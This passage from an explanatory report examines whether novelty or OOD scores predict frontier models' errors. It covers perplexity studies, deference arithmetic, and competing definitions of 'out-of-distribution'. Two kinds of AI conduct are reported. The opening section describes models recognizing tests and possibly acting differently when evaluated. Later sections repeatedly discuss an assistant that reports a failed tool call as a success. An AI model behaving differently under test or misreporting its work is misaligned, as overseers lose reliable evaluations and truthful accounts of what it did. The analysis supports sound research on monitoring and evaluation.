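$$\mathrm{TV} \ge 1 - \sqrt{2(1 - A)}$$

An AUROC of 0.95 implies a distance of at least 0.68, so the tests and the real transcripts clearly differ in ways the models can detect. The differences might be trivial, like the question marks in the arithmetic example.

Signs of test recognition also appear when a model isn't asked whether it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a laboratory that found internal representations consistent with test recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure was under 1% in real Claude.ai conversations that users had agreed to share.

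OpenAI tried to make a test as close to real use as possible. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to models, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had GPT-6 Astra continue from there while another model simulated the tools. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of these runs. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%, but that traffic came from several models, so part of the gap may be due to Astra itself.

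OpenAI considers a direct comparison more informative. It showed a judging model a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time. A judge that could not tell them apart would pick it 50% of the time, so the simulation was close to real use but still detectably different.

If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, good results may not carry over to real use. Bad results can also mislead, since a model may act carelessly if it treats the setting as artificial. AISI could not determine how much this influenced Astra in the cybersecurity exercises, where the model's reasoning often included the possibility that it was in a simulation.

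Some tests attract less suspicion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam mentioned being tested about as often on every test except the jailbreak test as it did on prompts from real use. Beam's developers caution that a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between a model suspecting a test because of the environment, such as an unrealistic file system, and suspecting one because of the task. Developers can make an environment more realistic. But the study points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models, so the task alone can give a model reason to suspect a test.

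## Whether novelty scores find a frontier model's errors

Developers mostly want a novelty score so that they can predict mistakes. A system that defers to a human whenever an input looks unfamiliar prevents errors only to the extent that the model gets those inputs wrong. An input can be familiar or novel, and the model can get it right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
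|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Writing a short Python function | Counting the coffee mugs in a picture |
| Novel input | Proving the Riemann hypothesis | Recognizing a photograph covered with stickers |

A novelty score works well if the model is usually right on familiar inputs and wrong on novel ones. It misses wrong answers to familiar inputs and raises false alarms on novel inputs that the model handles correctly. Both cases occurred with frontier models in autumn 2026.

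### Simple questions with wrong answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, tested whether 18 models from leading developers could answer simple questions correctly every time. One question asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions come in families of four close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts.

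No model passed every family. The top five were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts but passed only 85.8% of families on average. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%.

All five models had the necessary skills, since each scored 100% when one success over repeated attempts was enough. A novelty score computed from the question alone cannot predict which attempts at that question will fail, because it is the same for every attempt.

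The mistakes must have clustered in certain families, though. If a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time made its mistakes independently, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 52% to 72% of the time, and the actual pass rate was much higher. Kelly and colleagues classed 73% of all wrong answers as errors of visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, adds that 31% involved position, direction or path in an image and 23% involved miscounting objects. A developer could use this pattern to send counting questions about pictures to a human. That rule relies on knowing what the model is bad at, and it would work just as well if pictures of mugs were common in the training data.

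The exam overstates how often models fail at simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a draft question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts.

It is also unclear whether the questions are familiar to the models. The researchers wrote new questions that were meant to be easy for people. The web has many pictures of neon signs, for example, but probably little text that gives the colour of a sign's third letter.

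### A puzzle that is easy for people and new to the model

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows how much those two kinds of familiarity can differ. Bhatia trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Each solution started from a random board, and the trained model solved 99.9% of new random boards.

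Bhatia next gave it a board that was one move from being solved. The model made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where the right response was to stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none that easy. A six-year-old could solve the easiest board, but it was very unlike the boards this model was trained on.

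Even so, a standard novelty score could miss it. The training process was equally likely to draw any of the roughly 10 trillion possible boards, so a perfect model of the training boards would give the easiest board the same likelihood as every other. A score that counted the tiles already in place would flag it, but the developer would first have to realize that this feature matters.

The exam's questions may be unusual for frontier models in some similar way. Nobody outside the companies can check, because the training data is private. If the questions are unusual, the exam is not an example of failure on familiar inputs, but it is still evidence against judging familiarity by looking at a question.

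The families are also relevant to the similarity assumption behind deference, that what is safe on one input is about as safe on a nearby one. An agent that trusts itself on any question close to one it has handled well assumes that its competence carries over in the same way. The exam suggests that it often doesn't, at least when people judge which questions are close.

### Open problems with right answers

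On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the next day that both the statement and the proof are correct. In October, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption that the time needed to solve certain logic problems must grow exponentially with their size.

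Claude's training data cannot have contained a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed, so in that sense the task was new. But the hypothesis is among the most discussed problems in mathematics, so a novelty score computed from the request "prove the Riemann hypothesis" would probably be low. It would also have been low for a model from 2023, which had no chance of finding a proof, so the score would not reflect how much the chance of a correct answer has changed since then.

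One reply is that these proofs use familiar mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a *Quanta* report in which the number theorist Filippo Nuccio described the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a 265-page guide that includes a census of the published results the proof uses. The overall strategy adapts one that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on an analogue of the hypothesis.

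Developers also train models heavily on mathematics. Olmo 3's developers greatly increased the share of mathematics in the model's training data, and the leading companies have had strong reasons to do something similar.

The reply is largely right that the ingredients were familiar, which makes the proof an example of compositional novelty. But a novelty score that counted ingredients wouldn't separate this success from GPT-4's failures at adding in base 9. If familiar ingredients make the Riemann hypothesis a familiar problem, then base-9 addition is familiar too, since the web explains both addition and number bases.

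Mathematics also has an advantage that few other tasks share, because people can discard wrong attempts and publish the right one. According to Torres, *Quanta* contrasted Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. A list of solved problems leaves out the failed attempts. These results show that a model can succeed on something new, but they can't be used to estimate how much novelty raises the risk of error on an ordinary request.

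### Perplexity and the separation of true from false

Some evidence connects unfamiliar inputs with weaker performance. CLIP classified sketches more accurately when its training data contained similar images, and Hila Gonen and colleagues found in 2023 that language models do worse on prompts with higher perplexity. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* examined whether a model's knowledge also depends on familiar wording.

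*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* measured how well true statements can be separated from false ones inside a model. The researchers trained small classifiers on the model's activations at the last token of each statement. They also asked the model whether each statement was true, after six worked examples, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". They tested ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

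In Llama 3.1 8B, all the methods separated simple true and false statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The team then changed the wording without changing the facts by adding typos and stray punctuation, translating the statements, or rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). On all four question sets, the AUROC fell as average perplexity rose. The results were consistent when the team measured familiarity by counting word sequences in OLMo's public training data instead of using perplexity.

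The information itself had become harder to recover from the model. The researchers trained new classifiers on each altered set, so the classifiers had not simply failed to adapt to odd wording.

This is good evidence of a link, but it falls well short of showing that perplexity can pick out individual errors. Each data point in the study is a whole set of statements after one kind of change. The study shows that a set full of typos has higher average perplexity and a lower AUROC than the clean set. A detector has to rank individual requests, whose perplexity also depends on subject, length and vocabulary. Heavy typos can also destroy information. If a typo changes the name of a city, even a perfectly informed reader may not know whether the statement is true.

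Translating the statements into French or Spanish hardly changed their average perplexity, but it hurt the separation of true from false more than the rise in perplexity would predict. A perplexity-based detector would have missed that loss.

The model also did not separate true from false more robustly on topics with lower perplexity. Questions on electrical engineering had higher perplexity than questions on American history, but the AUROC on history fell much more sharply when the wording changed. The researchers conclude that a topic's coverage in the training data doesn't explain how robustly a model learns it. However, they judged coverage by perplexity rather than by counting texts on each topic. Technical terms can raise perplexity by themselves, so the training data may cover electrical engineering better than its perplexity suggests.

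The AUROC fell about as steeply on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original wording as it did on the full set. A correct answer to a question in its usual wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will recognize the same fact in an unusual wording.

It is hard to predict from these results how a frontier model would perform, partly because the trend with size depends on the method. The AUROC of the internal classifiers fell most steeply in the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and hardly at all in Gemma 3 4B. But when the models themselves judged whether statements were true or false, larger Llama models were slightly more robust. The models also had to judge each statement immediately, whereas current frontier models can reason at length before answering. A model that first corrects the typos or restores the usual word order may remove most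 of the problem.

### Low perplexity and a wrong answer

Perplexity can also miss an error completely, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* shows for a model that copies strings of zeros and ones. Suppose the model copies strings of zeros of any length with near certainty. In a standard transformer, changing one token of a prompt affects the output less as the prompt gets longer. Once the prompt is long enough, the model treats a string of zeros that ends in a 1 as if it were all zeros, and copies the final 1 as a 0 with near certainty.

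The perplexity of the correct copy barely reflects this, because it averages over every digit. If the string has 1,000 digits, and the model is practically certain of the first 999 but gives the correct final 1 a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity is 1.007, just above the minimum of 1. The paper proves that the logarithm of the perplexity approaches zero as such strings get longer, if the model is certain about the strings it copies correctly. Gemma 3 4B showed the same trend, although its results were noisy because it sometimes predicted the end of the line or of its turn too early.

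A detector in use can score only the model's answer, a string of 1,000 zeros, because it doesn't have the correct copy. The answer's perplexity is even lower.

Perplexity also mixes up being right with being sure. Consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions, is right with probability $a$, and always gives its chosen answer a probability of $c$. The logarithm of its perplexity on the correct answers is

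$$-a \ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

A model that is right 60% of the time and gives its answers a probability of 60% has a perplexity of 1.96. One that is right 80% of the time but gives its answers a probability of 99% has a perplexity of 2.53, because confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply. The model with lower perplexity therefore makes twice as many mistakes. When the researchers followed a model through training, distribution shift was a main cause of such reversals.

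None of this contradicts *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, because average accuracy can fall as perplexity rises even if some errors have a perplexity close to 1. The proof shows that such errors must exist under its assumptions, but it doesn't establish how common they are in ordinary use, where requests to copy a thousand zeros are rare.

### What a weak link means for deference

Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 requests and gets 50 wrong. A novelty score flags 10% of the requests the assistant gets wrong and 1% of those it gets right, and a human takes over the flagged ones. The score catches 5 errors, misses 45 and raises about 10 false alarms (1% of 950).

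The model answered a third of the 15 flagged requests wrongly, whereas 15 requests picked at random would include fewer than one wrong answer on average. The reviews are worth doing if an error costs more than three reviews. But even if the human reviewer never makes a mistake, reviewing the flagged requests only lowers the share of all requests with a wrong answer from 5% to 4.5%.

Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also flags many more correct answers. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, this detector has an AUROC of about 0.77, and other thresholds give the results below.

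| Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Requests for a human to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 10 | 15 |
| 25 | 25 | 141 | 166 |
| 40 | 10 | 399 | 439 |

A human would have to review 44% of all requests to catch four in five errors. These figures aren't especially pessimistic, since the best novelty score in the MOOD experiments caught fewer than 3% of the false reports about tools at the same false positive rate on familiar conversations.

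A better novelty detector would not necessarily help. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 requests are novel and the assistant gets 20 of them wrong, while the other 30 errors are spread over the 900 familiar requests. Errors are then six times as common on novel requests. Yet a detector that identified every novel request would still miss 30 of the 50 errors, because those occur on familiar requests. It would also send a human 80 requests that the assistant could have handled.

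The actual proportions for frontier models are unknown. Measuring them would take a large sample of real requests, a reliable way to grade the answers, and a score for how novel each request is relative to the model's training data. The companies that have the requests and the training data have not published such a measurement, and the public experiments on perplexity and truth only cover models with up to 70 billion parameters.

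### Asking the model again

A system can instead examine what the model does with a request. The simplest way is to ask the model whether its answer is right, which requires no reference distribution. But self-assessment also gets worse on unfamiliar wording. As perplexity rose in the tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the model's own judgements of truth got worse faster than the internal classifiers did.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. This suits the inconsistent mistakes in Humanity's First Exam, where the question alone couldn't separate a right attempt from a wrong one. If a model answers a question correctly three times out of four, the chance that five attempts are all correct is $0.75^5$, or 24%, so the five answers will disagree about three quarters of the time.

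Repeating the question doesn't help when the model is consistently wrong. Bhatia's puzzle model gave its first wrong move a probability of over 97%. If it sampled moves according to its probabilities, it would make the same mistake on five attempts in a row at least 86% of the time. So checking whether repeated answers agree can miss errors on the kind of input that a novelty score was supposed to catch, one that is rare in training and that the model confidently treats like the common ones.

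Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* that repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, and that two correct chains of reasoning may look very different. Comparing only the final answers avoids the second problem for arithmetic, but not for an essay or a business plan.

### Internal features of the answer

Liu and colleagues wanted a score that needs only one answer and no training. They treated generating each token as a classification problem, with the vocabulary's tokens as the classes, and borrowed scores designed for detecting OOD images.

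One of these scores measures how close the model came to choosing a different token. The model computes a logit for each token from its features, using a list of weights for that token. If the chosen token has logit $z_{\text{top}}$ and weights $w_{\text{top}}$, and another token has logit $z_c$ and weights $w_c$, the features would have to move at least this far before the other token overtook it:

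$$\frac{z_{\text{top}} - z_c}{\lVert w_{\text{top}} - w_c \rVert}$$

A small distance means a slight change in the features would have changed the text. The score scales this distance, then averages it over a set of likely alternatives and over all tokens in the answer. Wrong answers tend to have smaller distances.

The researchers tested this on multiple-choice questions about common sense, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The score, computed with 1,000 alternatives at each step, separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.69, a modest improvement over the 0.63 achieved by the answer's perplexity. If the scores are normally distributed, as before, an AUROC of 0.69 means catching about 5% of errors at a false positive rate of 1%, half as many as in the deference example.

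The original image detectors compared an input's features with the average features of the training data. Liu and colleagues thought that average was impractical to compute for a language model, because the training data is too large and often private, and a small sample could be biased. They instead used the model's weights to calculate the point where the logits of all tokens are as nearly equal as possible. In this Llama model, that point is the origin. When they used the average features of the benchmark's training questions instead, the AUROC of a related score fell from 0.66 to 0.63.

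Although the method comes from OOD detection, its final version measures how decisively the model chose its words, without comparing the input with any reference distribution. Liu and colleagues argue that detecting OOD inputs and detecting wrong answers are both problems of measuring uncertainty. Their results support using uncertainty to find errors, but they are not evidence that the wrong answers came from unfamiliar questions.

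A developer could also train a classifier on a model's internal features to recognize wrong answers. Liu and colleagues warn that such classifiers can be sensitive to distribution shift, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* cites several studies in which a classifier trained on one set of questions worked poorly on others. Retraining on new examples would fix this if the features still contained the information the classifier needs. But they contained less of it after that paper's wording changes, so retraining could recover only part of the loss.

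### Task demands and outside checks

ADeLe, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a language model to rate each question on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it requires. A predictor trained on the tested model's past results then uses these ratings to estimate that model's chance of success. The developers reported that this worked better than predictors based on embeddings, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. That makes sense, because a question in an unfamiliar format can still require familiar kinds of reasoning or knowledge.

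The method would have trouble predicting the two cases from autumn 2026. It would predict success on a question about the colours of letters in a neon sign, because the question requires little knowledge or reasoning, and failure on a request to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is about as demanding as a question can be. Predictions of this kind also go out of date when a new model has different strengths.

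When an answer can be checked independently, nobody has to predict whether the model will be right. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that independent programs accept the proof. Rubinstein ran a second, independently written checker over the 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on, and it found no errors. A checker applies the same rules to every step, so it is as reliable on a new kind of proof as on a familiar one.

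People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Experts have already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody can write a comparable specification for a good summary of a meeting. Software tests are only a partial substitute, because a program can pass every test and still be insecure.

Some everyday errors are still easy to check for from outside the model. If an assistant reports creating a gym playlist, for example, a short program could look up whether the playlist exists.

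## Proposed meanings of the term for web-scale models

People who use frontier models often explain a strange mistake by saying that the input was out-of-distribution. Models also fail on familiar inputs and succeed on novel ones, so this explanation is informative only if the term means something other than "the model got this wrong". Researchers and users have suggested several meanings, and three cases help to compare them: the fnurzle question that the model answered sensibly, a harmless request in Swahili, and a failed tool call that an assistant reported as a success.

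### Dropping the term

In a podcast interview released in March 2026, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that language models don't work well outside their training distribution. He said they can still seem very creative because the distribution is so large and its parts combine in so many ways. One of his examples was a C compiler that Claude had written in Rust. The training data contained compilers and plenty of Rust, so Howard saw the result as a blend of the two. He also described models turning from brilliant to foolish several times a day, and took each failure as a sign that the work had moved outside the distribution.

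A participant in an online discussion of the interview objected that "inside the distribution" now covers everything people have written and anything a model could make by recombining it. It is hard to think of anything this leaves out. Even the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis might count as inside, since its ingredients were familiar. The participant added that calling a failure OOD afterwards explains nothing unless one can predict the failures. As a better rule of thumb, the participant suggested that models usually fail because they lack information about the situation and what the user needs.

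This is a good argument against the stretched meaning, but not against narrower ones. When researchers trained CLIP without drawings and paintings, its accuracy on them fell by more than half, and "out-of-distribution" describes those test images well. Someone who wants to drop the term could instead say they have "a style missing from the training images", which is just as accurate and harder to stretch. That wording would work for experiments like this one, but for a commercial model it would be no easier to apply than "out-of-distribution", because outsiders can't check what is missing from the training data.

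### Naming the reference distribution

Another option is to keep the term but always say what the input is being compared with. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, do this for each training stage. An input $x$ is OOD with respect to stage $k$ if it is unlikely under that stage's distribution $\mathcal{D}^{(k)}$, for example because its probability falls below a threshold:

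$$p_{\mathcal{D}^{(k)}}(x) < \tau_k$$

A coding instruction in an unusual format might resemble the pretraining data but not the instruction-tuning data. If the model fails, it probably has the necessary knowledge but has trouble following the instruction, so rewording the request may help more than supplying facts.

The main objection is that the reference data is often hidden. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people outside the company may not have even a sample of a proprietary model's pretraining data. They reply that a system needs only usable signs that it is handling an input poorly. That may be enough for practical purposes, but such signs are evidence of the model's competence, not of how the input compares with the data from any training stage. A better reply is to choose reference data that someone can inspect, which makes the resulting claims narrower but possible to check.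 Feng and colleagues did this with the restricted training set for their guard models, and a company could do it by comparing today's requests with last month's.

Specifying the data also doesn't settle how to measure resemblance to it. The fnurzle question is almost certainly new to the web as a string, but its grammar and most of its words are ordinary. Wang and colleagues' examples show how easily the measure can change. The researchers count a question about yesterday's events as OOD, though people have asked "who won yesterday's match?" in those words for years. The question is likely under the pretraining distribution, which lacks only the answer.

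Their full definition calls an input OOD for a foundation model if it is OOD for any training stage relevant to the task. Most web pages don't resemble an instruction followed by a response, so many inputs are unlikely under at least one stage. Whether an input counts as OOD then depends on who decides which stages are relevant, and on whether they decide before or after seeing the model fail.

### Defining it by the application

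Developers can define OOD by a model's intended task instead of its training data. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, reviewed guardrails, which are programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. They considered it "very difficult, if not impossible" to define OOD inputs for a language model in general, partly because the training data is so large that nobody can say precisely what it lacks. For a particular use, they suggested counting an input as OOD if it is irrelevant to the main task or differs greatly from normal inputs. A request for a recipe would then be OOD for a bank's assistant, even if the model saw many recipes in pretraining.

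Some image researchers use a similar definition for CLIP. The user lists class names for CLIP to choose from, and the detector, as *NegRefine* (2025) describes it, flags pictures that belong to none of them. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) specifies that OOD is relative to the listed classes, not the pretraining data. A picture of a cat is OOD if the list contains only dog breeds, and adding "cat" to the list makes it in-distribution without any change to the model. A survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), adds that OOD in this sense is unrelated to CLIP's ability to generalize.

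However, this meaning doesn't indicate where the model is reliable. For example, CLIP may recognize cats perfectly, and the bank's assistant may make mistakes about interest rates. Defenders can fairly reply that the definition has a different purpose, since a bank may want to turn away requests for recipes even if its assistant would answer them well. Yang and colleagues already allowed for this by including inputs to which a model "should not" generalize as well as those to which it cannot.

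Safety engineers call the conditions in which a system is supposed to work its operational design domain. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) distinguishes this from OOD detection, which it applies to unusual or inconsistent outputs. Describing off-task requests as outside the operational design domain, rather than as OOD, would prevent some confusion. But neither term helps much with a general assistant, because it has no main task to which a request could be irrelevant.

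### Degrees of novelty

A participant in another online discussion asked how well a model should do on a task that is 99%, 80% or 50% similar to one it was trained on. They admitted that the percentages meant little without a way to measure similarity, but thought that dividing tasks simply into in-distribution and out-of-distribution lost too much detail.

An input can also be unusual in some respects and ordinary in others. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, lists new dialects, laws, tools and prompt styles among the changes that a language model may face. Zhao describes the distribution behind a test of a language model schematically as a product of three parts:

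$$Q_{\text{eval}} = Q_{\text{prompt}} \times Q_{\text{format}} \times Q_{\text{score}}$$

Real use can differ from the test in any of them, including how people judge the answers.

Taken literally, a product of feature probabilities treats the features as independent, which can hide an unusual combination. Suppose 2% of training conversations contain a failed tool call and half end with a report of success. Multiplying these gives the combination a probability of 1%, even if every assistant in the data reported its failures honestly and the combination never occurred. A description of novelty therefore has to cover combinations of features as well as individual ones.

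It also needs a unit of measurement. Zhao presents one that Ben-David and collaborators developed for classifiers that give yes-or-no answers. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers under consideration. Any two of them, $h$ and $h'$, disagree on some share of inputs from the training distribution $P$ and some share from the new distribution $Q$. The distance between the distributions is twice the largest gap between those shares:

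$$d(P, Q) = 2 \sup_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left| P(h(X) \neq h'(X)) - Q(h(X) \neq h'(X)) \right|$$

Estimating it requires inputs from both distributions but no correct answers. If $\epsilon_P(h)$ and $\epsilon_Q(h)$ are a classifier's error rates on the two distributions, then

$$\epsilon_Q(h) \le \epsilon_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(P, Q) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{g \in \mathcal{H}} \left( \epsilon_P(g) + \epsilon_Q(g) \right)$$

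The last term, $\lambda$, is small only if a single classifier can do well on both distributions. Suppose a classifier must judge whether the date 03/04/2026 falls in March, and the writers change from American to British. The input stays the same, so the distance is 0. But any answer that is right for one group is wrong for the other, so $\lambda$ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

There is no agreed measure of this kind for single requests to a language model, and checking many dimensions produces false positives. If a developer checks ten independent dimensions and sets each threshold to flag 5% of ordinary inputs, about 40% of ordinary inputs will be flagged as novel in at least one dimension ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). Someone who looks for novelty to explain a failure will therefore often find it by chance.

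The best reply is to choose the dimensions in advance and vary them one at a time. Researchers did this by changing how often a second setting for arithmetic problems appeared in pretraining. Reinforcement learning transferred the model's skills to that setting when it made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it made up 0.1%. Labeling the setting only as present or absent would have hidden this difference, since it was present in both cases.

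### Calling failures out-of-distribution

One reply to the fnurzle question proposed defining OOD inputs as unusual ones that may lead a model to respond unreasonably. Its example was a thought experiment in which only shouting a racial slur could stop a bomb from killing thousands of people. GPT-3.5 advised letting the bomb go off. The writer argued that this prompt could be classified as OOD because the model responds reasonably in most normal circumstances.

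The prompt is certainly odd, but the argument uses the bad answer as evidence that the prompt was OOD. If a bad answer is enough to make an input OOD, then "models fail out of distribution" is true by definition:

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{OOD}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{failure} \mid \text{in-distribution}) = 0$$

These equations hold for any model that sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds. A model that answers a random tenth of its questions wrongly would, by this definition, fail on every OOD question and on no others, even though its failures have nothing to do with its training data. The definition is circular, so it can't help anyone predict the next failure. Howard infers from a foolish answer that the request was outside the distribution, and this inference has the same weakness unless other evidence shows that the request was outside.

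*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also proposed a version of this definition for image classifiers. It counts an image as in-distribution when the model's prediction meets human expectations, which in practice meant matching the human label. This definition addresses two flaws in the usual tests, which reward a detector for accepting familiar images that the model misclassifies and don't measure the risk from blurred or stylized ones.

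The choice of which images count as in-distribution can change which detector looks best. On one classifier, Zhu and colleagues compared the top-probability score with GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients. The top-probability score's false positive rate was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's when all of ImageNet's validation images counted as in-distribution, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified images did.

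Evaluating detectors this way isn't circular, because a detector has to produce its score without seeing the human label, and the score may be wrong. The reasoning becomes circular only when someone calls the errors "out-of-distribution" and then uses that term to explain them.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call an input out-of-model-scope if the model's prediction on it is incorrect, and keep OOD for inputs that differ from the training data. Separating the terms makes it possible to test whether OOD inputs are usually out of scope. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the distinction and points out that training sets often contain images that the classifier gets wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) restates Guérin and colleagues' finding that OOD detection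 is at best a rough proxy for a model's errors.

### A test for any definition

A useful definition of OOD should meet two conditions. People must be able to judge whether an input is novel before they know the model's answer, and it must be possible to find that this judgement doesn't predict failure. Defining OOD inputs as those the model fails on meets neither condition. A definition that names the reference distribution meets both if it also fixes the measure of resemblance in advance. So does one based on degrees of novelty, if it fixes the dimensions in advance. The application-based definition also meets both, though it was never intended to predict errors.

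The term can be defined by a model's scope, provided that scope is judged without relying on the answer. The study of the landing system treats an input as in scope when the model's internal representation contains the features on which its final stage has been shown to rely. If those features are missing, the system should discard the prediction, even if the image looks normal and the output has high confidence. This check could be wrong, because a model might have the right features and still make a mistake. It also requires engineers to know which features matter, which is much easier for landing an aircraft than for responding to arbitrary text prompts.

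### The three cases compared

The table applies each proposal to the three cases. One proposal is to drop the term and ask instead whether the model lacked information, so for that proposal the table shows the answer to that question.

| Proposal | Fnurzle question | Harmless request in Swahili | Failed tool call reported as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the term | Nothing missing: the prompt defines the object | Nothing missing if the request is clear | Nothing missing: the error message is in the conversation |
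| Name the reference | New to the web as a string, ordinary in grammar | OOD for the guards' training set, not for the web | OOD for the guards' training set, probably not for the web |
| Define it by the application | OOD for a bank's assistant, not for a general one | Not OOD if the service accepts Swahili | Not OOD: the user asked for a normal task |
| Use degrees | Unusual object, ordinary language | Unusual language, ordinary request | Ordinary request, unusual pairing of error and report |
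| Define it by failure | Not OOD, because the answer was sensible | Unknown until the model answers | OOD, because the report was false |

If OOD is defined by failure, the label always matches the model's performance, but only because it is assigned after the result is known. Missing information does not explain the false report well, since the assistant had the error message. The application-based definition also fails to cover the false report, because the assistant was supposed to handle exactly that kind of request.

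If the guards' training set is the reference, the Swahili request and the false report are both OOD, but only the false report is a failure. Being OOD relative to this reference does not imply that anything is wrong, so the reference meets the second condition.

Even with a clear definition of "out-of-distribution", a score may not match it. The monitor that used Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all the safe Swahili conversations and very few of the false reports about tools. Feng and colleagues think a guard's features can lose distinctions that don't matter within its training set, which would explain why its internal representations of many new failures resembled those of its training data.
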